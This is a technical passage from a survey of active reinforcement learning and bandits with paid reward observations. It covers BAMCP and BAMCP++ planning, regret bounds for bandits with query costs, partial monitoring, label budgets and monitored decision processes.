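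Optimism and Thompson sampling replace the belief with a single model, so they ignore how the belief could change. *EUBRL* (2025) describes planning in the mean MDP, a milder shortcut with the same flaw. It uses the average transitions and rewards under the current belief and holds that belief fixed during planning. This often works well in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in active reinforcement learning it would never query a reward, since a query has value only if the belief can change within the plan. Planning with changing beliefs, however, is usually intractable because there are too many combinations of state and belief to list.

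### One simulation in BAMCP

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, avoid listing them. Their algorithm, BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning), simulates many possible futures before each real action and records them in a tree. Each node of the tree stands for one history of actions and observations, and therefore for one state and belief. For every action at a node, the program stores how often it has tried the action and the average return that followed. A single simulation has four steps:

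1. The program draws one complete environment from the agent's current beliefs and uses it for the whole simulation.
2. Starting from the present situation, it moves down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest score, which is the average return plus u·√(ln N / Nₐ). Here N counts the visits to the node, Nₐ counts the times the program took action a there, and the designer chooses u.
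3. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree, it adds a node for it. A simple rollout policy then picks the remaining actions, without adding more nodes.
4. It adds up the simulated rewards and uses the total to update the averages of the actions it took in the tree. This step is called the backup.

When the time is up, the agent takes the real action with the highest average at the top of the tree. It then uses what it observes to update its beliefs and starts a new search.

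Schulze and Evans gave each action in the tree two versions, one with a query and one without. Suppose there are two arms and 15 rounds, and a query costs 0.5. The program draws success rates of 0.3 and 0.9, and playing arm 2 with a query has the highest score. The simulated arm succeeds, so this round is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The rollout policy plays the other 14 rounds and earns 8, for a return of 8.5. If the first action averaged 7.2 over four earlier simulations, its average rises to 7.46. The rollout policy never queries, because it wouldn't use the answer.

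Each node ends up with the right belief even though the program never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. An environment in which arm 2 succeeds 90 per cent of the time reaches the node for "arm 2 succeeded" nine times as often as one in which it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Schulze and Evans used the prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours success rates near 0 and 1. Under this prior, the simulations that reach that node have an average success rate of 0.75 for arm 2, which is the estimate Bayes' rule gives after one success. If the simulated agent plays the arm without a query, it observes ⊥ whether the arm succeeds or fails. As the definition of ⊥ requires, both outcomes lead to the same node, so the average stays at 0.5, and the simulated reward still counts towards the return.

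Guez and colleagues proved that as the number of simulations grows, BAMCP's values converge to those of the Bayes-optimal policy, the best possible policy given the agent's prior. BAMCP also outperformed every other algorithm they compared on four standard test problems without query costs. In a maze with 264 states, it collected a total reward of 965, against 818 for the next best. But convergence is slow when two actions are almost equally good. In one test, the agent chose between an arm that always gives 0.5 and an arm with the belief Beta(17, 19). Exploring the uncertain arm is better, but the discounted returns are so close, 10.088 against 10.084, that BAMCP needed a great many simulations to detect the difference.

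### Optimism about branches

The score in step 2 is an upper confidence bound, which is a form of optimism. An agent that applies this kind of optimism to the real environment never chooses to observe a reward. That problem doesn't arise here because the program applies the optimism to its own calculations.

An agent that overrates a real arm plays it without paying to observe the reward, receives ⊥, and continues to overrate it. When the search program overrates a branch of the tree, it simulates that branch and receives the complete return, including rewards that the simulated agent didn't pay to observe. The branch's average then falls, and the program tries another. Optimism therefore works in the search as it does in an ordinary bandit, and a mistake uses computing time but loses no reward. Optimism in the search also doesn't change the agent's beliefs. The program still samples good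 and bad environments in proportion to their probability, and the simulated agent must act without knowing which one it is in.

Upper confidence bounds aren't ideal for tree search, though. They are meant to limit the reward lost during exploration, but losing simulated reward doesn't matter. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed only to find the best action would in theory be more appropriate.

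Convergence can also take too long for the guarantee to be useful in practice. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, construct a tree in which the agent can stop at any of D steps or continue. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of (D − 1)/D and each later stop gives less, but continuing to the end gives 1. Early results therefore make continuing look like a mistake. With D = 20, a version of the search with larger bonuses than usual needs at least 10^156,837 simulations to reach the best outcome once, and the standard version needs more. Few real problems are this bad, but a query poses the same kind of difficulty, because the branch that begins with a payment looks worse until the search finds the good decisions that follow.

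### Why BAMCP queries too little

Take the 15-round bandit again. An agent that never queries expects 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. If it queries once in the first round and then always plays the arm that looks better, it expects 0.625 in each later round:

0.5 − 0.5 + 14 × 0.625 = 8.75.

The query is clearly worth making, but if the simulated agent queries once and then picks arms at random, it expects only 7.5 − 0.5 = 7. The estimated value of a query under random play is therefore −c, the same as under optimism. For the query to break even, the simulated agent must play the better-looking arm in at least 64 per cent of the later rounds.

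BAMCP's rollout policy doesn't reach that level. It is a Q-learner trained on the rewards the agent has seen in the real environment, and at the start there are none. Schulze and Evans describe a vicious circle in which the Q-learner can improve only if the real agent queries, and the real agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns, which they don't while the rollouts are close to random. Even a trained Q-learner doesn't adapt during a simulation. If one arm has just succeeded ten times out of ten there, the rollout is still as likely as before to choose the other.

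To check whether this problem was specific to paying to observe rewards, Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP on Double-Loop, an ordinary MDP in which two loops of equal length start from the same state. The best policy is to go all the way round the left loop every time. The agent knew the rewards but not the transitions. BAMCP did very well with loops of length 4, the size Guez and colleagues had used, but its performance dropped rapidly as the loops grew. At length 10, BAMCP with 10,000 simulations per decision did no better than a simple Q-learner. A random rollout must pick the right action at every state to get round the left loop, so its chance of success halves with each added state. Exploring the end of the loop is worthwhile because the agent could use what it learns there many times, but random rollouts almost never simulate this repeated use.

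The same circle appears in meta-reinforcement learning, where a program trains on many environments to learn how to explore a new one. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) calls it a "chicken-and-egg problem": learning to use information well requires good exploration, and vice versa. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, demonstrate it with a bandit whose first arm always gives an above-average reward, but not the highest possible. Early in training, the agent finds better arms but doesn't reliably return to them, so exploring lowers its total reward and it learns not to explore. A standard method, RL², earned 56 on average. Norman and Clune trained one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combined them only after training. The combination earned 128, slightly more than Thompson sampling at 123.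 These experiments had no query cost, so the circle can arise without one.

### Two changes in BAMCP++

Schulze and Evans's own algorithm, BAMCP++, changes both the rollouts and the way the tree grows.

In the new rollouts, the Q-learner learns during the simulation. Each simulation starts with a fresh copy of the Q-learner trained on real rewards, because each takes place in a different sampled environment. Whenever the simulated agent pays to observe a reward, the copy updates on it. The rollout uses the copy to choose actions, picking those with higher Q-values more often. After ten simulated successes on one arm, the rollout will therefore mostly play that arm, and the extra reward makes up for the cost of the simulated query.

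Changing the rollouts in this way makes each simulation slower, but the search is still guaranteed to converge, because the tree eventually covers every possible history and the rollouts no longer matter. Schulze and Evans compare the idea to AlphaZero, a game-playing program in which a fast neural network guides a tree search.

The other change, delayed tree expansion, reduces noise in the value estimates. Over 15 rounds, the return of a random rollout in the bandit has a standard deviation of about 4, mostly because the sampled arms may be good or bad. A query costs 0.5 and can raise the expected return by little more than 1, so after a few unlucky simulations, the upper confidence rule may rarely select it for a long time. BAMCP++ therefore runs several rollouts from a new node before using the rule to select among that node's actions. Averaging 100 rollouts would cut the standard deviation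 of the estimate from 4 to 0.4. Schulze and Evans chose the number of rollouts by searching over possible values.

### Results on the two-arm bandit

Schulze and Evans tested both algorithms on the bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and a query cost of 0.5. They did 100 runs for each horizon up to 40 rounds, with 200,000 simulations per decision. Their target was an agent that pays for three queries but plays the better arm in every round, earning 30.5 on average over 40 rounds. This target is demanding because a real learner doesn't know at first which arm is better and has to guess.

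Above 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to it in most cases, while BAMCP stayed closer to an agent that plays at random because it hardly queried. In separate tests with 30 and 50 rounds, a Bayes-optimal agent would certainly have queried in the first few rounds, but BAMCP almost never did with 30 rounds and rarely did with 50. When BAMCP did query, it used the information, so the problem was that it underestimated the value of a query beforehand.

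BAMCP++ also failed with fewer rounds. One query is worthwhile on this prior if there are at least six rounds, but Schulze and Evans found that BAMCP++ still did poorly at 12. At a horizon of 15, even after 100,000 simulations, it estimated that not querying was better. They explain that a query is optimal only if the agent plays flawlessly afterwards. This is a little too strong, since at 12 rounds an agent that queries once breaks even if it picks the better-looking arm 68 per cent of the time. But at six rounds the figure is 90 per cent, so most simulations that begin with a query do end badly when the horizon is short.

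The size of the tree adds to the problem. At each node the simulated agent can play either of two arms, with or without a query. A query shows either a success or a failure, so six different nodes can follow, two without a query and four with one. Each simulation adds at most one node, so 200,000 simulations could cover every possible outcome of the first six rounds, but not of the first seven. Beyond that the program depends on its rollouts.

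### Late Fork and random MDPs

In Late Fork, the corridor with a choice only at its end, the best agent queries only at the fork. Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP++ on the three-state version, with 50 runs for each horizon. It came close to the highest possible return with more than 17 episodes, both when it knew the transitions and when it knew only which actions were available in each state. With 20 episodes, its probability of querying was zero along the corridor and positive at the fork. It needed no special rule to skip the unavoidable rewards, because observing one never led to a better choice later in its simulations.

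Late Fork is effectively a two-armed bandit, so a Bayes-optimal agent that knows the transitions would query even with a horizon of six episodes. As in the bandit, BAMCP++ needed a much longer horizon to do well.

The larger tests used 25 random MDPs, each with five states and three actions, and bigger versions of the forks. BAMCP++ again ran 200,000 simulations per decision. The next table gives the average returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

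| Environment | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 (8.8) | 55.7 (16) | 48.5 (17) |
| Late Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 (0.7) | 26.1 (2.9) | 25.1 (9.0) |
| Late Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 27.4 (0.2) | 25.6 (2.5) | 25.7 (8.2) |
| Early Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 (1.9) | 24.5 (2.5) | 22.8 (11) |
| Early Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 (3.7) | 23.7 (2.5) | 22.8 (10) |
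| Late Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 (0.7) | 46.3 (7.6) | 41.7 (12) |
| Late Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 (1.0) | 45.2 (5.3) | 42.1 (13) |
| Early Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 (3.2) | 43.2 (8.8) | 40.1 (17) |
| Early Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 (6.9) | 42.9 (5.5) | 39.3 (16) |

On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned more than First-N without making more queries, which suggests that it chose better places to explore and to query. But these MDPs suited BAMCP++, because Schulze and Evans drew them from the distribution it used as its prior, while First-N has no prior. Both algorithms were also tuned on MDPs of this kind. The difference of 4.5 is small compared with the standard deviations, so it would take more than 25 MDPs to establish its size.

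On the forks, the best algorithm depended on the number of episodes. BAMCP++ did best in all four tests with 30 episodes, while First-N did best in all four with 50. On the larger Early Fork, BAMCP++ earned 79 per cent of the maximum reward, which is 1 per episode in all these environments, over 30 episodes. Over 50 episodes it earned only 66 per cent, and even the mind-changing rule beat it.

### Costs now, benefits later

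A longer horizon makes information more valuable, so it should make queries easier to justify, as it did in the bandit, where a query can improve every later round. But the program also has to look further ahead. The larger Early Fork has ten states and five steps per episode, so 50 episodes take 250 steps. All the rewards along each branch matter, and the agent may have to pay for several of them before it can tell which branch is better.

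In a simulation, the agent incurs those query costs immediately, but the benefit comes later, a little in each episode, and only if the agent keeps choosing the better branch. Schulze and Evans conclude that a simulation must contain purposeful play over many steps before it can show that a query is worthwhile. They gave BAMCP++ the same 200,000 simulations per decision in every environment, so it had the least chance of finding such a sequence on the longest task. First-N queries everything at first without working out whether the information will be worth the query cost, and 50 episodes give it enough time to benefit from what it learns.

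More simulations would help, but at 200,000 per decision, one run of the 250-step task already takes 50 million, while First-N needs only a counter for each state-action. Better rollouts may be more promising. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) notes that planners without learned components need no training, but the quality of their search is limited by their rollouts and bounds. It cites BetaZero, a newer planner that guides its search with trained neural networks. The Q-learner in BAMCP++ is a modest step in this direction, but at the start of a task it has no real rewards to learn from.

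### Comparison with cheaper bandit algorithms

Tucker and colleagues later ran the two-arm bandit test with algorithms that need much less computation, again with 100 trials for each horizon. The mind-changing rule did better than BAMCP++. It came as close as BAMCP++ had to the agent that queries three times and always plays the better arm, and it also did so at shorter horizons, where BAMCP++ had played no better than chance until about round 15.

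Tucker and colleagues' own algorithms did worse than random play at their usual settings. One of them, Fixed-N, calculates the number of queries in advance from the horizon and the query cost. With 40 rounds, its formula gives about 100 queries, so it would query in every round and earn at most 12, against 20 for random play. The formula contains a parameter δ, normally a limit on the probability that the algorithm's confidence bounds fail, which Tucker and colleagues had set to 0.5. When they raised it to values as high as 250, too large to be a probability, Fixed-N and another of their algorithms matched or beat both BAMCP++ and the mind-changing rule. They found these values on the same bandit that they used for the comparison, so the result shows what the algorithms can do with good tuning and is not a guide to their performance on a new problem.

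Neither comparison covers bandit problems with many rounds. Tucker and colleagues left BAMCP++ out of their main experiments, which ran for up to 100,000 rounds, because it takes so much computation.

In a bandit, BAMCP++ also does more work than necessary. Schur and colleagues proved that the queries can all come first, so no planning is needed after the first round without a query. With two arms and 40 rounds, the exact calculation then has to consider only 135,751 combinations of observed successes and failures, fewer than the 200,000 simulations that BAMCP++ runs before one decision. The theorem doesn't cover MDPs, where querying later can be better.

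## How much a price on rewards slows learning in bandits

Mathematical proofs can establish how well any bandit algorithm could do, whereas tests on particular bandits can only compare algorithms. Over n rounds of an ordinary bandit, a good algorithm's regret grows roughly as √n. If the agent has to pay for every reward it sees, every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least roughly as n^(2/3). When rewards are free, only crude rules such as epsilon-greedy have regret that grows this fast.

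### Four classes of games

Both rates come from partial monitoring, a general theory that includes active bandits. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) describes a partial monitoring game with two tables. One gives the loss for each action under each possible outcome, and the other gives the symbol the agent sees. In each round, the environment picks an outcome and the agent picks an action without knowing the outcome. The agent then sees the symbol but not the loss.

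A bandit with a query cost fits this description. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, arm B either succeeds or fails, and the agent can pay c to see B's reward. The next table combines this game's two tables and shows payoffs instead of losses.

| Action | Payoff if B succeeds | Payoff if B fails | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 0.5 | 0.5 | ⊥ |
| Play B without a query | 1 | 0 | ⊥ |
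| Play B with a query | 1 − c | −c | Success or failure |

Games of this kind fall into four classes, according to how fast the worst-case regret of the best algorithm grows. Small changes to the table produce all four:

- In trivial games the regret is zero. If A paid 1, the agent could always play A and would have nothing to learn.
- In easy games regret grows as √n. If c were zero, the agent could query every time it played B, as in an ordinary bandit.
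- In hard games regret grows as n^(2/3). The game in the table is hard if c is positive, because the agent can learn about B only through an action that is never the best one.
- In hopeless games regret grows in proportion to n. Without the last row of the table, the agent could never find out whether B is better than A.

Krueger and colleagues use this classification to place active bandits in the hard class. They also note that it doesn't account for the size of the query cost, which is a constant and so doesn't affect the growth rate. Partial monitoring algorithms are designed to achieve the best growth rate without taking the query cost into account, although the best number of queries depends on it.

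### Why close arms are expensive to tell apart

An average over N rewards has an error of about 1/√N, so an agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two arms whose success rates differ by Δ. In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses at most Δ in expected reward each time it plays the worse arm, so its total loss is about 1/Δ² × Δ = 1/Δ. If it must also pay c to observe each reward, it loses at least c per observation however close the arms are, and the total is about c/Δ².

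The agent can avoid this expense by settling on one arm without knowing whether it is better. If it picks the worse arm, it loses Δ·n. The next table compares these costs over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constant factors.

| Gap Δ | Observations needed | Their cost if queries are free | Their cost at 2 per query | Loss from settling on the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 2,000 |
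| 0.06 | 278 | 17 | 556 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 100 |

If queries are free, the agent loses the most when the gap between the arms is about 0.01, or 1/√n, and it then loses about 100, or √n. At a price of 2, it still loses only about 100 at that gap, because it can pick an arm without querying. The worst gap is now about 0.06, where the agent loses more than 500 whether or not it learns which arm is better. In general, the worst gap is where the loss from learning, c/Δ², equals the loss from not learning, Δ·n. That gap is about (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret there is about c^(1/3)·n^(2/3).

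### How many queries to make

Suppose the agent divides N queries evenly among K arms. Each estimate is then off by about √(K/N), and the arm that looks best may be worse than the true best by about that much. The total regret over n rounds is roughly

cN + n·√(K/N).

More queries raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of queries,

N = (n·√K / (2c))^(2/3),

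and a regret of about 1.9·(cK)^(1/3)·n^(2/3). With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a query cost of 2, N is about 230. The queries cost about 460 and the remaining loss is about 930. At a price of 50, N falls to 27. Each time the price rises eightfold, regret doubles and the number of queries falls to a quarter.

This sketch ignores the reward the agent loses by playing worse arms while it queries, which matters when c is small. In the example, the formula gives more than 10,000 queries once the price falls below about 0.007. The agent should then query in every round, and its regret again grows as √n. The sketch also ignores the noise level of the rewards and the logarithmic factors that appear when all of an algorithm's estimates must be reliable at once.

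More importantly, the formula fixes N in advance for the worst gap. If the success rates are 0.2 and 0.8, a handful of queries is enough, and most of the 460 would be wasted. The sketch also describes only one algorithm, so it can't rule out a better one.

### Proofs for a single price

Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, proved both an upper and a lower bound for adversarial rewards. Such rewards follow no fixed distribution and may form the worst possible sequence for the algorithm, so regret compares the agent with the single arm that did best over the whole sequence. In each round the agent can look at the rewards of any number of arms, even ones it didn't play, for c each. Seldin and colleagues' algorithm has a regret of order

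(cK·ln K)^(1/3)·n^(2/3) + √(n·ln K),

and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case except in the logarithmic factors. Their agent never has to play a bad arm to learn about it, but its regret still grows as n^(2/3). The price alone is therefore enough to slow learning.

Tucker and colleagues proved a lower bound of order c^(1/3)·n^(2/3) for random rewards, where the agent can see only the reward of the arm it plays. Their proof uses K coins, all fair except one, unknown to the agent, which comes up heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. After N observed flips, the bias changes the probability of anything the agent might do by at most ε√N, so with few observations the agent can't favour the biased coin by much. Tucker and colleagues set ε to (c/n)^(1/3), the worst gap from the calculation above. The agent must then either pay to observe about (n/c)^(2/3) flips or give up about ε·n in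 reward, and either way it loses about c^(1/3)·n^(2/3). The final bound contains the factor K − 6, so the proof works only for more than six arms. Schur and colleagues later proved a lower bound for two or more arms with normally distributed rewards.

Tucker and colleagues also designed algorithms that reach this rate. Worth-it-Width keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound for every arm. The highest lower bound is the reward that the agent can count on if it commits now. The agent stops querying once no arm's upper bound exceeds that reward by more than

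w = (8c·ln(2Kn/δ) / n)^(1/3),

where δ limits the probability that the confidence bounds fail. If two arms differ by w, finding out which is better can cost as much as playing the worse one for the whole horizon. Before it stops, the agent compares the arm it would commit to with the arm that could exceed it by the most, and queries whichever of the two it has observed less.

Fixed-N works with any bandit algorithm whose regret over N rounds is at most b·√N, provided its average regret gets no worse after the queries end. Total regret is then at most cN + n·b/√N. This is the formula from the sketch with b in place of √K, so the number of queries that minimizes the bound is (n·b / (2c))^(2/3).

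The constants in these guarantees lead to many queries. For the upper-confidence-bound algorithm in Tucker and colleagues' experiments, b is 8·√(K·ln(Kn/δ)). With two arms, 10,000 rounds, a price of 2 and their setting of δ = 0.5, b is about 37, and Fixed-N makes about 2,000 queries, compared with the 230 estimated in the sketch. Worth-it-Width can make about 2,600 if the arms are nearly equal. Fixed-N's queries alone cost about 4,100. An agent that picks arms by coin toss loses less than that unless the success rates differ by more than 0.8. This helps explain why the mind-changing rule, which has no such guarantee, did better at high prices.

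In experiments with two arms and a price of 1, Fixed-N had the same regret whatever the gap, because its observations don't affect when it stops querying. Tucker and colleagues also tried an agent that chose arms by upper confidence bounds and queried until one arm's lower bound exceeded the other's upper bound. It did about as badly as an agent that queries in every round. It rarely played the arm that looked worse, so that arm's upper bound stayed too high for the agent to stop querying. Querying the less observed of the two leading arms solved this problem for large gaps. For small gaps, the agent still did much worse than Worth-it-Width because it kept paying to separate arms that were almost equal.

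A third algorithm, Delta Max Regret, queries when one more observation would reduce an upper bound on future regret by more than c. It can also handle contexts, which are facts the agent sees before each choice, such as a description of the user. The agent learns more from rewards in some contexts than in others, so the algorithm can query only in those. Tucker and colleagues tested it on records of articles shown on Yahoo's front page, with prices of 0.01 and 0.1. It did as well as a regression model fitted to all the data for free, while Fixed-N requested more labels than it needed. They describe the contextual version as a heuristic and prove no regret bound for it.

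### When rewards may be random or adversarial

An agent can soon stop querying if rewards come from fixed distributions, but if they are adversarial it has to keep querying, because an arm that did badly early on may do well later. Tsuchiya and Ito's algorithm doesn't have to be told in advance which case applies. As in Seldin and colleagues' setting, the agent can query arms it doesn't play.

The algorithm gives each arm a probability of being played. In every round, it observes each arm's loss with a small probability r and divides any loss it observes by r. This makes its loss estimates right on average, even though most losses stay hidden. As the algorithm becomes more certain to play one arm, r falls and it pays for fewer observations.

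With adversarial rewards, Tsuchiya and Ito's bound is of the same order as the one Seldin and colleagues proved. With random rewards and a single best arm, regret grows only as

max(c, 1)·K·ln K·ln n / Δ²,

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. This doesn't contradict the n^(2/3) rate. The logarithm describes one fixed bandit as the horizon gets longer, while n^(2/3) describes the worst bandit for each horizon, whose gap shrinks as n grows. The query cost still makes a difference for a fixed bandit. The bound grows as 1/Δ² when the gap shrinks, while the bound for UCB1 in an ordinary bandit grows only as 1/Δ.

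*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) extends these results to contexts that consist of d numbers. In the adversarial case, its two algorithms have a regret of about (cKd)^(1/3)·n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A simple example shows why the bound depends on d. If there are d unrelated and equally common kinds of user, the agent faces d separate bandits with n/d rounds each, so the total regret is d·(cK)^(1/3)·(n/d)^(2/3), which equals the bound.

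Baudry and colleagues' algorithms differ more when rewards are random. One algorithm's regret grows as ln n, but its bound can become very large if some contexts are rare. The other avoids this problem, but its regret bound grows as (ln n)³. Both require the exact distribution of contexts, which a real recommendation system would have to estimate.

### Prices that differ between arms

Schur and colleagues return to random rewards without contexts and give each arm its own query price. They first prove that an agent loses nothing by making all its queries at the start and then playing a single arm without querying. Krueger and colleagues had argued informally that an optimal agent behaves this way. The theorem covers all policies, including randomized ones.

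The proof converts an arbitrary policy into one that makes all its queries first. The new agent simulates the old policy from the first round to the last. Whenever the old policy queries an arm, the new agent actually plays and queries that arm, then feeds the reward into the simulation. If the old policy plays an arm without querying it, the new agent adds the arm to a list and postpones the round, since the old policy learns nothing from it. After the simulation ends, the new agent draws one arm at random from the list and plays it for the remaining rounds.

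For example, suppose that over six rounds the old policy plays A without a query, queries B, plays A without a query, queries B again, and then plays B twice without a query. The new agent queries B twice first, which leaves the list A, A, B, B. It then picks A or B with equal probability and plays that arm for the remaining four rounds, so its expected reward is the same as from playing each arm twice. It also pays the same price for the same queries, so its expected regret is unchanged. In practice, an agent would usually do better to play the arm that looks best after the last query than to pick one at random.

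The proof requires reward distributions that stay the same over time. It also wouldn't work for contextual bandits, because an agent can't move a query earlier if it is about a user who hasn't arrived yet.

For independent arms, the worst-case regret depends on the sum of the prices. Schur and colleagues' algorithm C3-GP has a regret of about

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)^(1/3)·n^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors, and their lower bound has the same form. If all the prices are equal, the sum is cK, as in the sketch. If nine arms cost 1 each and a tenth costs 91, the sum is 100. An algorithm that treated every arm as if it cost 91 would have a sum of 910, and its bound would be about twice as high.

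Schur and colleagues write that their bound grows as K^(1/3) and that those of Tucker and colleagues grow as K^(2/3). The K^(1/3) bound clearly improves on the bound for Worth-it-Width, which is proportional to K. But the bound for Fixed-N is proportional to b^(2/3), and b grows roughly as √K for the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, so that bound already grew as about K^(1/3).

The larger advance is for arms with related rewards. C3-GP models the mean rewards of all the arms together as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution in which similar arms tend to have similar means. Observing one arm therefore reduces the uncertainty about similar arms. In the regret bound, the cost-adjusted information gain, Γ, replaces the sum of the prices. Γ is the most that n observations could reveal about the arms that cost at least v, added up over every price level v. It stays small if there is little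 to learn about the expensive arms, even if their prices are very high.

C3-GP works as follows:

1. It queries the arms it is most uncertain about, for at most n^(4/7) rounds. With a horizon of 2,000, this is 77 rounds.
2. It picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound as the incumbent.
3. It scores every other arm by how far its upper bound exceeds the incumbent's lower bound, and adjusts the score so that expensive arms and arms that could turn out very bad become less attractive. The arm with the highest score is the challenger.
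4. It queries the incumbent or the challenger, using a similar score to choose between them, and returns to step 2.
5. When no challenger's score reaches a threshold λ, it stops querying and plays the incumbent for the remaining rounds.

The threshold λ limits the loss after the last query to λ·n, and the queries cost about Γ/λ². Balancing the two, as in the sketch, makes λ proportional to (Γ/n)^(1/3) and the regret proportional to Γ^(1/3)·n^(2/3). Whether any algorithm could do better when arms are related is still an open question.

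Schur and colleagues' second algorithm, GP-C-LUCB, takes advantage of clear gaps between arms. It queries whichever of the incumbent and the challenger is more uncertain, without comparing their prices. If the arms are independent, one arm is best and the horizon is long enough, its regret is at most a sum over the arms, up to logarithmic factors in n. An arm with gap Δ and price c contributes

(Δ + c) / Δ².

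The best arm contributes its price divided by the square of the smallest gap. At a price of 2, an arm with a gap of 0.1 adds 210 to the sum, compared with 10 if queries are free. Schur and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains the same sum for any algorithm whose regret eventually grows slowly on every bandit.

In simulations with 50 related arms, both new algorithms had lower regret than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width at every horizon tested. They also did better on a test built from power plant data, with 16 arms and prices between 1 and 5. When Schur and colleagues raised the highest price in their simulations, C3-GP's regret hardly changed, because it could learn about the expensive arms from cheaper ones nearby. But these tests suit the new algorithms, because Worth-it-Width can't use the relations between arms, and Schur and colleagues ran both older algorithms as if every arm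 had the highest price. They also left the mind-changing rule out of the comparison.

### A price or a budget

If a label budget limits the agent to at most N rewards, it no longer has to decide how many are worth buying. Its loss is about n·√(K/N), the second term of the sketch. For 500 labels, two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 630. The formula for the best N shows that an agent would choose to buy exactly 500 labels at a price of about 0.63 each. If the project could get more labels for less than that, it would gain by increasing its budget.

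*Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) studies a label budget that may grow over time. The simplest policy uses every label as soon as it becomes available. The paper shows that this works surprisingly well when everything is random. But regret can grow in proportion to n, for example when an adversary controls the contexts, because the agent may have no labels left when an unfamiliar kind of case appears.

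Under confidence-budget matching, the agent chooses an arm optimistically but queries its reward only if the arm's confidence interval is wider than about 1/√B, where B is the budget available so far. At a budget of 100 the threshold is 0.1, so the agent stops querying an arm once its interval is narrower than that. When the budget reaches 400, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the agent may query the same arm again.

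*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Merlis and colleagues, gives bounds on both the regret and the number of queries. Its algorithm also uses upper confidence bounds. Merlis and colleagues find that bandits with several equally good best arms differ fundamentally from those with only one, which isn't true of ordinary bandits. No number of observations can show which of two equal arms is better, so an agent that queries until it knows would never stop. Worth-it-Width does stop, because it quits querying once the possible difference between the arms is too small to justify the query cost.

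The upper end of an arm's confidence interval shows how good the arm could be, and the width shows how much the agent still has to learn about it. Plain optimism uses only the upper end, so it never pays to observe a reward. Confidence-budget matching uses the upper end to choose an arm and the width to decide whether to query its reward. Worth-it-Width and C3-GP also use upper bounds to find a challenger, but they stop querying at a threshold that depends on the price and the horizon.

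## When rewards cannot always be bought: monitored decision processes

In the problems so far, an agent that pays to observe a reward always sees it. In practice, the person who judges the agent may be away, a sensor may be broken, or the agent may have to go to another room before anyone can see what it does. Monitored decision processes (Mon-MDPs) describe such cases by adding a second process, the monitor, which controls which rewards the agent sees.

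### The environment and the monitor

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a Mon-MDP as two linked processes. The environment is an ordinary MDP, and the monitor has states, actions and rewards of its own. At each step the agent sees both states and picks a joint action, one part for the environment and one for the monitor. Then:

- The environment produces its reward r_E and moves to a new state, as in any MDP.
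- The monitor produces its own reward r_M, which the agent always sees, and moves to a new state that can depend on what the agent did in the environment.
- In place of r_E, the agent receives a proxy reward, which is either a number or ⊥.

The agent tries to maximize the expected value of

(r_E + r_M in step 1) + γ·(r_E + r_M in step 2) + γ²·(r_E + r_M in step 3) + …

The discount factor γ, 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. As before, unseen rewards count towards the total. A monitor is truthful if the proxy reward is always either r_E or ⊥, and all the algorithms in this section rely on the monitor being truthful.

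Active reinforcement learning is the case where the monitor has one state and two actions, asking (r_M = −c) and not asking (r_M = 0). Parisi and colleagues tested this monitor and four others.

| Monitor | How the agent gets to see rewards | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Random | It has no control: each non-zero reward stays hidden half the time | None |
| Ask | It makes a query | 0.2 per query |
| Button | It pushes a button in one square, which turns monitoring on or off | 0.2 per step while monitoring is on, and 2 for ending an episode with it on |
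| Random experts | It picks the one expert out of four who is available at that step | 0.2 for the right expert; a wrong choice earns 0.001 |
| Level up | It takes a series of correct monitor actions; a mistake sends it back to the start | 0.2 per action |

The monitor affects what the agent sees but never changes r_E. A household robot's water spill, for example, is equally bad whether or not its owner is there to see it. The agent can therefore use what it learns while monitored when it is unmonitored. It keeps a reward model, which is a table of the average observed reward for each environment state and action. When it receives ⊥, it uses the average from this table instead of zero in its Q-learning update. The agent still has to find a way to observe the rewards it needs to fill the table.

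### The corridor with a button

Parisi and colleagues show the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts one square from the small coin. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button.

Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and the large one 1, the large coin is five steps away, and monitoring costs 1. An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are worth 1. It then has three plans to compare:

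- Take the left coin without pushing the button, for an apparent return of 1.
- Take the right coin without pushing the button, for 0.99⁴, or 0.96.
- Push the button and then take the right coin, for less than zero.

The agent takes the left coin and sees ⊥ instead of a reward, so the left coin still looks as good as the right one and is closer. It therefore makes the same choice in every episode and earns about a tenth of the reward it could.

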